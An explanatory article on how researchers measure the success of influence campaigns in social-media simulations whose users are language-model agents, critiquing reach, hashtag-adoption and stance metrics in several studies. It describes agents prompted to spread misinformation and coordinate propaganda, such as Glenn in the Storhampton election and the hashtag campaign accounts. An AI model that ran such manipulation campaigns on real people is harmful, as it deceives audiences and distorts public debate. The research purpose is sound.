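# Measuring whether influence campaigns succeed in social simulations populated by language-model agents

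## What these simulations contain and what they record

A social simulation with language-model agents is a computer model of an online network in which every user is a software agent. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes each agent's posts and often chooses what the agent does next. Researchers use these simulations to study influence campaigns, organised efforts to promote a claim, a hashtag or a candidate on social media. They instruct some agents to run a campaign, leave the others to behave as ordinary users, and report how far the campaign got. The method lets researchers run experiments they could not ethically run on real voters, and gives them a full record of events, which platforms rarely provide.

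Campaign accounts are the agents that pursue the influence goal. Papers also call them IO (information operation) agents, red accounts or operators. Audience agents are the simulated ordinary users, also called "organic", "benign" or "civilian" agents. Papers measure a campaign's success with four kinds of metric. Reach is the share of audience agents that encountered campaign content at least once. Narrative adoption means that audience agents repeat the campaign's hashtag, claim or framing in their own posts or re-shares. Stance shift is the change in an agent's measured position on a statement from before it encountered the campaign to after. Fragmentation is how much the network splits into groups that interact mostly among themselves.

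### The parts of a simulation

An agent is mostly text, and its persona is the part of the prompt that tells the model whom to play. *BotVerse* (Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Alex89", who is 35, male, Canadian, liberal, agnostic, university-educated and wary of posts that seem exaggerated. Whenever Alex89 is due to act, the software sends the model this persona and a description of the current situation, and the model returns an action or a post.

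A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the simulator has to supply any information an agent carries from one call to the next. BotVerse stores past posts and chooses which ones to put back into the prompt by how recent they are and how many likes and reposts they drew. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which replicates a Reddit-like technology forum, gives its agents no memory; the server passes in the thread history and the agent's interests each time. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), an agent's new opinion depends only on its current stance, its stubbornness, its relationship to the sender and the incoming post. The agent has no record of whether it has seen a slogan before, so this design can't provide evidence about the effects of repetition.

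Around the agents sits a platform. A follower graph lists who follows whom; it is directed, as on X, so A can follow B without B following A. A feed rule then decides which posts each agent receives. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, gave each agent up to 100 posts per step, half from accounts it followed and half drawn at random from the rest, which is a wide window in a network of 50 agents. Other rules rank posts by popularity. *Knowledge Boundary and Persona Dynamic Shape A Better Social Media Agent* (2024) scores an unread post as

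score = ∛(likes × reblogs × comments) / √(followers of the author).

The formula multiplies the three counts, so a post with no comments scores zero however many likes it has. Small details like this determine which agents see the campaign at all.

Agents have a fixed set of actions: post, reply, re-share, like, follow, or stay silent. In *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulator built to study misinformation and its moderation, they can also report a post. The language model may not be what chooses the action, so this is worth checking in each paper. Orlando and colleagues describe agents that select actions autonomously, but according to their appendix, a random draw against a threshold of 0.5 determined the selection and the model wrote the content. This makes it hard to tell how much of an agent's activity is a reaction to anything.

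Most simulators advance in discrete steps. In each step, the agents receive their feeds and act, and then the platform updates its counts and connections. A step may represent half an hour, an hour or a day. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) uses one-day steps, with 100 agents reading the news, posting and revising their attitudes to immigration over 15 simulated days. Instead of using steps, BotVerse has events on the network or an agent's own schedule trigger each action. A run is one complete execution from one random seed. The record of a run is its event log, a time-stamped list of who did what to which post. Better-instrumented systems also log who received each post.

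### One post, from writing to behaviour

Suppose a campaign account writes a post with the campaign's hashtag. The log stores the text, and the feed rule places the post in some audience agents' feeds. The post is then visible to those agents, but an agent may not open the app during that step. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates visibility from encounter and creates an exposure record only for an encounter. An exposure is a recorded event in which content reaches an audience agent. For a language-model agent, this means the software has pasted the content into the agent's prompt.

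The model then interprets the post in light of the persona and the rest of the prompt. The agent's stance may change, and so may its behaviour: it may re-share the post, use the hashtag or follow the campaign account. None of these steps guarantees the next. An agent can re-share a post without changing its stance, because its prompt describes a lively social-media user. An agent can also adopt the campaign's view without ever posting.

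| Link | What happens in the software | How a researcher knows | Measure that reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | The model generates the post | Log | None of the four; this is campaign output |
| Made visible | The feed rule selects the post for an agent | Log | Reach, in its loosest form |
| Seen | The post enters the agent's prompt | Log, if the system keeps exposures | Reach |
| Interpreted | The model processes the post with the persona | No direct record | None directly; some stance measures estimate it |
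| Stance changes | Later answers or opinions differ | An instrument must infer it | Stance shift |
| Behaviour changes | The agent posts, re-shares, follows | Log | Narrative adoption (what it repeats); fragmentation (with whom it interacts) |

Every re-share or reply is also a new post with its own audience, so the chain feeds back into itself. These indirect posts can far outnumber the campaign's own. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026), two opposing campaigns address a network of 30 audience agents. In a single run, the audience writes 1,020 opinions, while the campaigns send at most 50 messages. Most of what an agent reads there comes from its peers. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) notes that a shift observed in a network may reflect direct persuasion, amplification by peers, or competition between opposing narratives. Measuring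 the difference before and after a campaign is not enough to distinguish between these causes.

### What the log holds and what an instrument must infer

The simulated platform logs posts, re-shares, follows and exposures as it runs. Two analysts with the same log will get the same counts if they agree on definitions, such as whether a post that was twentieth in the feed counts as seen. Narrative adoption can only partly be counted this way. A text search can find a hashtag, but a person or a model has to judge whether a post repeats a claim in other words.

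A simulation stores an agent's belief, such as what Alex89 thinks of a candidate, only if the researcher creates a field for it. One way to measure belief is with an elicitation prompt, a question put to the agent outside the simulated conversation. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) was an early example, interviewing agents before and after a simulation and asking each question three times because the model's answers vary. Another way is to make stance a stored variable. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, the model receives one of eleven verbal descriptions of the agent's stance and returns an updated one, which the simulator converts to a number between −1 and 1. This number is stored in the data like a re-share, but it is less solid because it is still based on a model's answer to a question.

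Researchers can also leave the agents alone and score their writing afterwards with a judge model, a language model that rates content or agents. In Nasim and Fay's simulation, agents rewrite a short opinion every round. After the run, a model from a different family scores each opinion from −1 (full rejection of the claim) to +1 (full acceptance). Nasim and Fay had assigned the agents' starting attitudes, so they could check the judge's scores against them, and the two correlated at 0.97. This check is useful, but it covers only the opening statements, which the agents wrote to match their assigned attitudes, and no human readers have confirmed the scores.

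Scoring afterwards also prevents the measurement from affecting the agents' behavior. Some designs lack this advantage. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), a prompt for a simulated 28-year-old worker lists his friends, the posts he liked last time, the days left before the election and "Your previous voting likelihood: 2/4", so the earlier measurement becomes one of the influences on the next.

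### From Schelling to language models

Simulated populations are much older than language models. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces agent-based modelling to Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation in the early 1970s. The modeller gives many simple agents a local rule and observes what pattern emerges in the population. Opinion models represent each agent's opinion as a number. In DeGroot's model, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around it; Friedkin and Johnsen added a pull back towards the starting opinion; in bounded-confidence models, agents ignore views too far from their own. The modeller can read an agent's stance directly because it is a variable in the model. However, a campaign is also represented only as a number, so the content of its messages has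 no effect. By the 2010s, agent-based modelling had lost ground to data analysis, as critics objected that modellers made up the rules and seldom tested them against real-world data.

Language models gave simulations agents that could read and write. *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, placed such agents in a small artificial town and gave each a memory stream, a running list of observations from which the software retrieves relevant entries. Two or three times per simulated day, the model also received an agent's 100 latest entries and proposed questions that those entries could answer. It then stored its conclusions as new memories, which the paper calls reflections. Within about a year, researchers had moved such agents onto social media. The *Knowledge Boundary* sandbox of March 2024 ran on Mastodon, an open-source platform similar to Twitter, and *Y Social*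 (2024) offered a "digital twin" of a social platform for what-if experiments.

### The Storhampton election

Later in 2024, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues connected Concordia, a Google DeepMind library in which a central controller manages the daily lives of language-model agents, to a working Mastodon server that the agents could open like a phone app (*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*). They believed they were the first to use a real platform, but the sandbox from that March had already done so. They added an election, a manipulator and a regular poll, which gave the system all the parts of a campaign experiment.

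The election is for mayor of Storhampton, a fictional town of about 2,500 people. Bill promises tax breaks for local industry, and Bradley promises environmental regulation and social programmes. All agents follow both candidates. Any two non-candidate agents follow each other with probability 0.2, and if they don't, one follows the other with probability 0.15. Every agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A run covers 24 simulated hours in half-hour steps. At each step the software runs two polls, one asking agents to name in one word the candidate they want to vote for and the other asking them to rate each candidate from 1 to 10.

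Puelma Touzel and colleagues compared three scenarios, each with 20 agents and with 100. In the control, the voters' goal was to "have a good day and vote in the election". In the second scenario, every voter's prompt also said they cared only about a stable job, not the environment. In the third, one agent, Glenn, had instructions to win votes for Bill by underhanded means, including misinformation, and used the app at a higher base rate than the others.

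In the control, Bradley led at first, but his lead disappeared on its own over the day. The added sentence about jobs put Bill ahead from the first step. With Glenn among 20 agents, Bradley's lead was mostly gone after five steps. With Glenn among 100, the run looked much like the control. The paper attributes the difference between the two sizes to dilution, with one manipulator being too few for the larger town. That may be right, but each scenario was run only once at each size, so the difference could also be due to chance. Because Bradley lost his lead in the control too, the evidence for Glenn's influence is how quickly that lead shrank in the single 20-agent run.

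The control makes this visible. A matched baseline is a run with the same audience, platform and measurement rules but no campaign. Directional lift is the movement towards the campaign's goal minus the movement in that baseline. Part of a baseline's movement comes from agents talking to one another. Drift is the stance movement that would occur without any campaign or peer influence, for instance because the underlying model leans one way. Puelma Touzel and colleagues suspect that such a lean explains Bradley's early lead. The sentence about jobs shows how much a few words of set-up can affect the results. An artefact is a measured effect that comes from the way someone built the simulation or phrased the question, not from the process under study.

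In 2025 Orlando and colleagues had ten campaign accounts spread a hashtag among 40 audience agents. They counted behaviour, whereas the Storhampton team had polled opinion. BotVerse, a demonstration from March 2026, placed 150 disinformation agents among 350 sceptical ones but gave no outcome figures. By August 2026 Olejnik and colleagues had run a campaign on 100,000 audience agents. Nasim and Fay kept their population at 30 but completed 992 runs, with a matched baseline for every condition. Repeated runs with matched baselines are more useful than larger populations for finding out whether a campaign had any effect.

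### Claims about the simulator and claims about people

The Storhampton paper says in its abstract that partisan manipulation of agents "can affect election results". The election is a tally of one-word answers from 20 or 100 copies of a language model with different prompts. The claim could mean only that Glenn's presence changed the tally under these prompts, this feed and this model, which baselines and enough runs can establish. It could also mean that an account like Glenn's could swing a vote in a real town. More runs can't establish that, because they would all rely on the assumption that these agents respond to posts as voters do.

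To get from one to the other, a simulation needs what Larooij and Törnberg, following the simulation methodologist Robert Sargent, call operational validity, which means that its output is accurate enough for the model's purpose. They argue that researchers often validate the wrong thing. For example, a study of how a platform's algorithm affects users may show that the synthetic posts read like human posts, even though its result depends on how and when users react to one another. Simulations of influence campaigns can have the same problem. An agent can write a convincing post in the voice of a 35-year-old Canadian and still change its mind far more or less easily than such a person would.

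The more careful researchers make this distinction themselves. Nasim and Fay write that their findings characterise artificial populations "rather than human opinion dynamics", and Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. Such warnings are easy to forget because the variables have names like "trust", "vote" and "support". When one of these papers reports a fall in trust, it means that a score the researchers defined fell among agents they created.

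## Reach: counting who saw the campaign

A campaign can't directly affect an audience agent that never sees its content, so it is natural to count contact first. The count can also help defenders decide whether to respond. *Simulating Online Behaviours and Threat Patterns for Training against Influence Operations* (Oliveri, Dey and Gadek, 2025) describes simulated networks for training analysts and notes that a failed or limited campaign may not be worth the effort of countering it.

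Reach is the share of audience agents that see campaign content at least once. The exposure count is the total number of exposures, including repeats. Suppose a campaign produces 2,000 exposures among 1,000 audience agents. Reach is 100% if every agent has two exposures, but only 10% if 100 agents have twenty each and the rest have none. Second-hand reach is the share of audience agents that see campaign content through other audience agents, for example when an agent that follows no campaign account reads a campaign post because a friend re-shared it.

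An agent counts as reached after one exposure, so reach can rise during a run but never fall. If each post an agent reads has a 1% chance of coming from the campaign, the agent has a 63% chance of having seen the campaign after 100 posts and a 99% chance after 500. Running the simulation for longer therefore raises reach even if the campaign doesn't improve.

### What counts as contact

The loosest definition of reach counts a post as seen once it appears in an agent's feed. If the software pastes the whole feed into the agent's prompt, the agent reads every post that appears. Orlando and colleagues used a wide, half-random feed in a small network, so nearly every audience agent would have campaign content in its prompt within a few steps, whatever the campaign wrote.

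A stricter definition requires a read event, which means that the agent opened the post. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues at the University of Murcia (2026) use this definition in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*. They define reach as the fraction of audience agents that consume campaign content at least once, and compute it from read events for messages that campaign accounts wrote. Reads of an audience agent's own paraphrase of the campaign's claim therefore do not count.

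In IO Factory, Olejnik and colleagues use a third definition of reach, the share of audience agents that have a recorded interaction with a campaign account.

The same run could give three different values for reach under these definitions. An agent that scrolls past a campaign post counts as reached under the first but may not under the other two. If one paper reports a reach of 50% and another reports 90%, the difference may be due entirely to their definitions.

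### The Murcia experiment

The Murcia study runs on a simulator that the same team described in *Agent-based simulation of online social networks and disinformation* (Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues, 2025). Agents take turns, and on each turn the software shows the agent a feed of posts, comments and shares from the accounts it follows. The agent then reads, posts, comments, shares, likes, follows or unfollows. The action is drawn from a table of probabilities that depend on the agent's last action, personality and user type. For example, "lurkers" mostly read, and "debaters" often reply. The language model writes the text of posts and comments but does not choose the action, so an audience agent is no more likely to share after a gripping post than after a dull one.

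For the 2026 study the team built networks of 1,000 agents and varied the share of campaign accounts across 0%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 45%. The authors describe the higher shares as stress tests. They ran every configuration with five random seeds and tested three types of campaign:

- In Narrative Release, campaign accounts introduce a new narrative through ordinary posts and replies. The topic was immigration.
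- In Narrative Support, campaign accounts first watch the discussion, identify the dominant narrative, and then back it with posts, replies, likes and shares. The topic was China, Europe and the United States.
- In Counter-Narrative Reaction, campaign accounts also identify the dominant narrative, but they only reply to posts that express it, arguing against them. The topic was the Russia–Ukraine war.

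Narrative Release had low reach with few campaign accounts, and results varied a lot between seeds. Its reach passed 80% when campaign accounts made up 30% of the network and came close to 100% at 45%. Narrative Support typically reached more than 80% of the audience at every campaign share, and often almost all of it. Counter-Narrative Reaction exceeded 90% in four of five runs with only 4% campaign accounts, and reached nearly everyone from 15% upwards. According to the abstract, amplification had the greatest reach, but the body of the paper ranks Counter-Narrative Reaction first on both reach and opinion change, and the plotted results fit that ranking better.

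The team also asked agents about the narrative before and during the run, and turned the answers into a belief vector and a divergence score. The direction of belief change did not follow reach. Under Narrative Release, agreement with the immigration narrative fell over time when there was no campaign. A small campaign mostly slowed the fall, and a large one turned it into a rise. Under Narrative Support, agreement rose even in the baseline, and the campaign added only modest gains despite reaching most of the network. Under Counter-Narrative Reaction, agreement with the original narrative rose in the baseline but fell at every campaign share, most at the high ones.

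Most of the movement in agreement with Narrative Support would have happened anyway, even though its reach alone would suggest a great success. Buitrago López and colleagues conclude that exposure and persuasion "should not be treated as equivalent outcomes", and their data support this, at least inside their simulator.

The ranking of the three campaign types has much weaker support. Each type ran on its own topic, so it is unclear whether counter-messaging works better than amplification in this simulator or the model's agents are easier to move on Ukraine than on China. The authors acknowledge this and say the comparison holds only within the scenarios they tested. Topic could also affect reach. In the two reactive types, a campaign account acts when a post matches the target narrative closely enough, so the campaign has more chances to act on a topic where the audience writes many matching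 posts.

Reach also determines whose beliefs enter the results, because the team assessed only audience agents that the campaign had reached. When a small release campaign reaches a minority, that minority probably contains more agents that follow many accounts or read a lot. The 0% condition has no campaign, so the baseline curve must come from a group chosen differently. This difference in selection could explain part of the gap between a campaign curve and its baseline.

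### How much of reach is arithmetic

With enough campaign accounts in a network, an ordinary user will follow one by accident. Suppose that an agent follows *k* accounts picked at random and that a share *r* of all accounts belongs to the campaign. Each pick misses the campaign with probability 1 − *r*, so all *k* picks miss with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. The chance of following at least one campaign account is

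expected reach = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

Ten is a reasonable value for *k* in the Murcia networks. The earlier simulator paper reports an average of 9.96 connections per agent in networks of 1,000 agents, although the 2026 study does not give the figure for its own runs. With *k* = 10, expected reach is about 34% when campaign accounts make up 4% of the network, 80% at 15% and 97% at 30%. This calculation is illustrative and does not appear in any of the papers. The table shows how expected reach changes with the number of accounts an agent follows.

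| Campaign share | Everyone follows 5 | Everyone follows 10 | Everyone follows 20 | Half follow 2, half follow 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18% | 34% | 56% | 30% |
| 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% | 61% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | 75% |
| 45% | 95% | 99.7% | almost 100% | 85% |

The last column has the same average number of follows as the "follows 10" column but lower reach, because agents that follow two accounts often miss the campaign, while agents that follow 18 were almost certain to see it anyway. Follow counts are also uneven in both real and simulated networks, so the formula tends to overstate accidental contact when *k* is an average.

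Observed reach minus expected reach is more informative than observed reach alone. For Narrative Release, little or nothing remains after the subtraction. The campaign's reach passed 80% at a share where random following alone would give 97%, or 75% in the unequal network. Buitrago López and colleagues correctly call this campaign type "volume-dependent", but anyone could have predicted that from the follower graph before the first post.

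The two reactive campaign types, by contrast, reached far more agents than expected. At a 4% share, Counter-Narrative Reaction had a reach above 90% in most runs against an expected 34%, a gap of more than 56 percentage points. For Narrative Support, the gap was about 46 points or more. The paper attributes this to campaign accounts joining discussions that are already active. That is plausible, but the simulator's feed, as described, shows an agent only what the accounts it follows produce, and the paper doesn't trace how a campaign reply gets to readers who don't follow the account that wrote it. Re-shares by audience agents could carry it. The reactive campaigns may also have written more messages, which would give each follower more chances to read at least one. Release accounts post when their turn comes, while reactive accounts respond to events outside the normal order of turns, and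 the paper gives no message totals for the three types.

Random following is a simplification. *Synthetic generation of online social networks through homophily* (Buitrago López, Pastor-Galindo and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2025) describes the method that generates these follower graphs. Each account links mainly to accounts of similar age, occupation and interests, then to some friends of friends and a few distant accounts. The number of links it attempts depends on a "social influence" score, so some accounts have many more links than others. The simulator also gives campaign accounts profiles that resemble their target audience, which makes ties with that audience more likely. Agents similar to the target will therefore encounter the campaign more often than the formula predicts, and dissimilar agents less often.

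A research team has the graph, so instead of relying on the formula it can count the audience agents that follow at least one campaign account when the run starts and subtract their share from the observed reach. Subtracting the reach of a matched baseline changes nothing, because the baseline contains no campaign accounts and its reach is zero by definition. A better comparison would be a placebo run, in which the same accounts in the same positions post equally often about something harmless. Any reach above the placebo's would come from what the campaign said or whom it chose to answer. For Narrative Release in the Murcia simulator, the difference should be close to zero by design, since the text of a post doesn't influence what audience agents do next.

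### The same reach in two different campaigns

In IO Factory, the set-up seems to have fixed reach almost completely. Olejnik and colleagues ran two designs, one with a campaign to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other with a campaign to lower trust in public institutions. Each design had 13 active runs with 10,000 audience agents and 1,000 campaign accounts. Final reach was 0.494 in both, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across runs.

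If content mattered much to reach, two campaigns with different topics, different goals and separately generated messages would be unlikely to have the same reach to three decimals. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a 49.4% chance of contact, reach would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.005, but the reported spread is smaller. This also suggests that for many agents contact was close to certain, or close to impossible, before any message was written. These are inferences, and the paper does not explain why the two figures match.

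The follower graph may explain the reach of 0.494. One in eleven accounts belonged to the campaign, so an agent following seven accounts at random would have a 49% chance of following at least one campaign account. This match is only suggestive, because the seven was calculated from the observed reach. The campaign schedule is another possible explanation. IO Factory moves a campaign through ten phases, and one of them, "integration", normally ends when reach passes a threshold, so the software partly enforces the level of reach. But campaign accounts stay fully active in the next phase, so the threshold alone would not hold reach at 0.494 unless few new agents were left to contact.

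Exposure counts varied much more between runs than reach did, by 11% to 14% compared with 0.6%. The software evaluated about 495,000 exposures (standard deviation 71,000) for each of the two goals in the first design, and about 597,000 (standard deviation 66,000) in the second. These totals include encounters with any content that entered the measurement, not only campaign posts. When reach is fixed or close to 100%, the number of campaign exposures per agent can still distinguish one run from another.

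The second-hand figures are harder to interpret. "Civilian-mediated reach" was 9,267 in the first design and 9,391 in the second. If this counts distinct audience agents, over 90% of them met the campaign through their peers, almost twice the direct share. But audience agents passed on very little. The measure of relay activity was 0.154 in the first design and only 0.002 in the second, where second-hand reach was higher. Second-hand reach therefore probably includes looser connections than re-shares, such as talking to an agent that had itself met the campaign. Reports should state the counting rule for second-hand reach, even more than for direct reach. Cascade measures, such as how far a message travels from agent to agent and how varied its audience becomes, belong with narrative adoption.

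### An exact count of a configured quantity

Reach is the most exactly recorded of the four kinds of outcome measure. The software records which post it put in which prompt, so counting reach requires neither a judge model nor asking agents about their views.

That exactness applies only to contact under one feed rule. In the Murcia simulator, feeds contain only posts, comments and shares from followed accounts, so a like does not put a post into any new feed. On a platform that ranks posts by popularity, the same likes from the same campaign accounts could show a post to thousands of strangers. Buitrago López and colleagues list the fixed follower feed and the absence of recommendation systems and moderation among their limitations, and they did not test how the placement of campaign accounts in the graph affects the results. In the training simulator of Oliveri and colleagues, which uses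 rules instead of language-model agents, contact also depends on the designer's choices. The designer sets the probability that each type of user follows each other type, and casual users get a low probability of following bots. Raising that probability would give a bot campaign more direct contact even if its messages stayed the same.

Reach also doesn't measure persuasion, because the software logs an exposure when a post arrives, before the model processes it. An agent that finds the post ridiculous adds as much to reach as one that changes its mind. In IO Factory, both campaigns reached 49.4% of the audience, but the campaign against public institutions moved its target score more than twice as far from the baseline as the other campaign moved either of its two target scores.

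## Narrative adoption: counting who repeats the message

An audience agent can read a campaign post and ignore it, so measuring narrative adoption requires deciding which posts repeat the campaign's message. Researchers usually search for a marker planted at the start, compare texts numerically, or use a judge model to classify the posts.

### Finding the message in the audience's posts

A planted marker is a string, usually a hashtag, that only the campaign accounts know when the run begins. An audience agent that uses it almost certainly got it from the campaign, either directly or through other agents. A text search finds every exact copy, but it misses agents that argue the campaign's case in their own words, and it can miss variants of the hashtag. In *Simulating hashtag dynamics with networked groups of generative agents* (Jha, Priniski and colleagues, 2025), agents wrote hashtags about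 the Fukushima nuclear disaster and earned a point for matching a neighbour. Agents running on the model Qwen2 fused two ideas into one long hashtag, which probably reduced their matches. A text search also counts hostile uses as adoption, such as "Stop posting #VoteBill, he has no plan."

Text embeddings can catch paraphrases because they turn each post into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The researcher picks a threshold and counts posts above it as repeating the message. But posts on the same topic are similar whatever side they take. In the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, posts by audience agents had an average similarity of 0.61 to 0.64, although half of those agents opposed the campaign's politics. The average for posts by campaign accounts was 0.86 to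 0.91. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore count much of the ordinary conversation as adoption. A rebuttal that restates a claim before denying it could pass a much higher threshold.

A judge model can separate support from rebuttal if the researcher asks it to. Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested language models on this distinction with pairs of harmful statements and replies that countered them. The longest run of words shared by a reply and its target averaged 3.4 words, so a text search for the claim's wording would catch many replies too. GPT-4 misclassified 23% of the replies to misinformation as using the claim and missed 4% of the real uses. GPT-3.5-turbo misclassified only 8% of the replies but missed half of the real uses.

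If 20 audience posts support a campaign's claim and 80 rebut it, a judge with GPT-4's error rates would count about 19 of the supporting posts and 19 of the rebuttals as adoption, for a total of 38, almost double the true number. Gligorić and colleagues reduced these errors by explaining the distinction in the prompt, and newer models may do better.

| Method | What it misses | What it counts wrongly |
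|---|---|---|
| Planted hashtag | Paraphrases, altered hashtags | Mockery, rebuttals, re-shares made for other reasons |
| Embedding similarity | The same claim in very different words | Other posts on the topic, rebuttals that restate the claim |
| Judge model looking for a topic | Framing that never names the topic | Any mention, including opposition |
| Judge model looking for a claim | Changes of tone or opinion without the claim | Some quotations and rebuttals |

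### The hashtag experiment

Orlando and colleagues gave ten campaign accounts a candidate to promote and a hashtag to spread among 40 audience agents. The candidate was fictitious, according to *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), an article by one of the universities involved. The team based the audience's profiles on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Twenty audience agents shared the campaign's political outlook ("aligned") and twenty opposed it. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for 50 steps.

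The experiment compared three levels of coordination:

- In Common Goal, each campaign account knew the candidate and the hashtag but not who else was in the campaign.
- In Teammate Awareness, the prompt also named the other campaign accounts.
- In Collective Decision-Making, the accounts also reviewed their results every five steps and each proposed three recommendations. A separate agent ranked the proposals and sent the five most popular back to them.

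The October 2025 preprint reports three runs per setting, while the version for the April 2026 ACM Web Conference reports ten. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets for the adoption shares.

| Measure | Common Goal | Teammate Awareness | Collective Decision-Making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 (0.19) | 0.47 (0.06) | 0.54 (0.01) |
| Re-shares with the hashtag | 0.40 (0.08) | 0.44 (0.02) | 0.47 (0.04) |
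| Comments with the hashtag | 0.20 (0.06) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.23 (0.01) |
| Audience re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Audience comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Cascade size, three runs / ten runs | 3.84 / 3.74 | 4.26 / 4.22 | 4.56 / 4.37 |
| Cascade depth, three runs / ten runs | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| Cascade breadth, three runs / ten runs | 2.71 / 2.70 | 3.08 / 3.04 | 3.24 / 3.19 |
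| Audience diversity | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates works nearly as well as planning together. But the Teammate Awareness prompt both named the teammates and told the accounts that they must actively coordinate and that coordination "is not optional". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the names from the effect of the instruction to coordinate.

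The evidence for what the paper calls a "surge" in hashtag use is weak. The share of original posts with the hashtag rose by 0.12 from the lowest to the highest setting, while its standard deviation in Common Goal was 0.19. Orlando and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because they had few runs.

The nine mean adoption shares and their standard deviations are also identical to two decimals in the two versions, although the cascade figures changed when the team added seven runs. The added runs would be very unlikely to leave all eighteen numbers unchanged, so the adoption shares in the conference version probably still come from the original three runs.

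### Whose posts are in the count

The adoption shares in the table probably include the campaign's own posts. According to the caption, they cover "all posted tweets", and the paper defines them as the proportion of posts that contain the hashtag, without limiting this to posts by the audience. The paper lists the proportion of audience agents that adopted the hashtag as a separate measure, and shows the number of adopters only as curves over time.

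Whether the count includes the campaign accounts' own posts matters a lot when those accounts make up a fifth of the network. Suppose each of the 50 agents writes ten posts, and the campaign accounts put the campaign's hashtag in all of theirs. Then 20% of all posts contain the hashtag, even if no audience agent uses it.

The campaign's own posts could also explain the difference between settings. In a hypothetical example with the same 500 posts, audience agents use the hashtag in 170 of their 400 posts in every setting. If the campaign accounts use it in 40 of their 100 posts, the overall share is 0.42, the paper's figure for Common Goal. If they use it in all 100, the share rises to 0.54, the paper's figure for Collective Decision-Making, although the audience's behavior hasn't changed. This explanation is plausible because one of the strategies the campaign accounts settled on in Collective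 Decision-Making was to use shared phrases consistently.

The share of re-shares has the same problem. The campaign accounts mostly re-shared one another's posts (83% of their re-shares in Common Goal and 96% in Teammate Awareness), and many of those posts would carry the hashtag.

The choice of denominator matters more in some designs than in others. In the simulation by Nasim and Fay, the audience writes at least twenty times as much as the campaigns, so counting the campaigns' messages as adoption could add no more than about five percentage points. The safest measure in any design is the share of audience agents that used the marker in a post they wrote themselves. The share of audience posts is less reliable because one agent that posts often can raise it.

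### How much copying happens anyway

Orlando and colleagues count a re-share as adoption if the original post contains the hashtag. An agent can therefore adopt the hashtag without writing it, and may do so by chance. If an agent re-shares ten random posts from a feed where one in five contains the hashtag, the probability that it adopts the hashtag at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

In the experiment, agents aligned with the campaign adopted the hashtag faster and in greater numbers than agents that opposed it, so their choices were not entirely random. This difference is better evidence that the content mattered than the overall level of adoption is, but it may only reflect a model re-sharing posts that fit the political profile in its prompt.

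Models also differ in how readily they copy a hashtag. In the Fukushima game, Jha and colleagues compared networks of agents with groups of people playing the same game. The people steadily converged on a few shared hashtags. Agents running on Gemma and Qwen2 converged more slowly, agents on LLaMA-3 hardly converged at all, and the hashtags of agents on DeepSeek-R1 became more varied. Unlike ordinary simulated users, these agents were explicitly rewarded for matching. In a second game, about the 2022 presidential election in the Philippines, the most common hashtags disproportionately named the first candidate listed in the prompt. A campaign promoting that candidate could appear to succeed only because the prompt listed the candidate first.

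As with reach, a placebo run can correct for this, but a matched baseline can't. In that run, the campaign accounts would promote a neutral hashtag, and the researcher would subtract its adoption from the campaign hashtag's adoption.

### Time and exposures before adoption

Orlando and colleagues measured the delay between an audience agent's first interaction with a campaign account and its first use of the hashtag:

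Δt = t(adoption) − t(first interaction).

An interaction is a re-share, a comment or a follow. Adoption is an original post or a re-share with the hashtag. The team didn't count comments as adoption because they are reactions to other posts and therefore a weaker sign of success.

For aligned agents, the delays clustered around zero. Orlando and colleagues explain that many agents first interacted with the campaign by re-sharing one of its posts. If the post contained the hashtag, that re-share counted as both the first interaction and the adoption, so the delay was zero by definition. Such a delay is weak evidence of how quickly the agent was persuaded. Some delays were negative because the agent had picked up the hashtag from its feed before interacting with any campaign account. Agents that opposed the campaign took longer, and their delays varied more.

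The team also counted how many campaign posts with the hashtag an agent had encountered before adopting the hashtag itself. Over 80% of aligned agents adopted it within ten exposures, while opposing agents needed substantially more. The count includes posts the agent interacted with and posts that reached its feed after it followed a campaign account. It leaves out recommended posts from accounts the agent did not follow, so the team calls the count a lower bound.

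The count could miss many exposures, because up to 50 posts in an agent's feed at each step came from accounts it did not follow. If a fifth of those 50 posts came from the campaign and half of the campaign's posts carried the hashtag, the agent would have about five uncounted exposures per step. An agent recorded as having ten exposures could then have had several times that many uncounted ones. The conference version describes the count as including algorithmic recommendations, but it doesn't explain how this changed the results.

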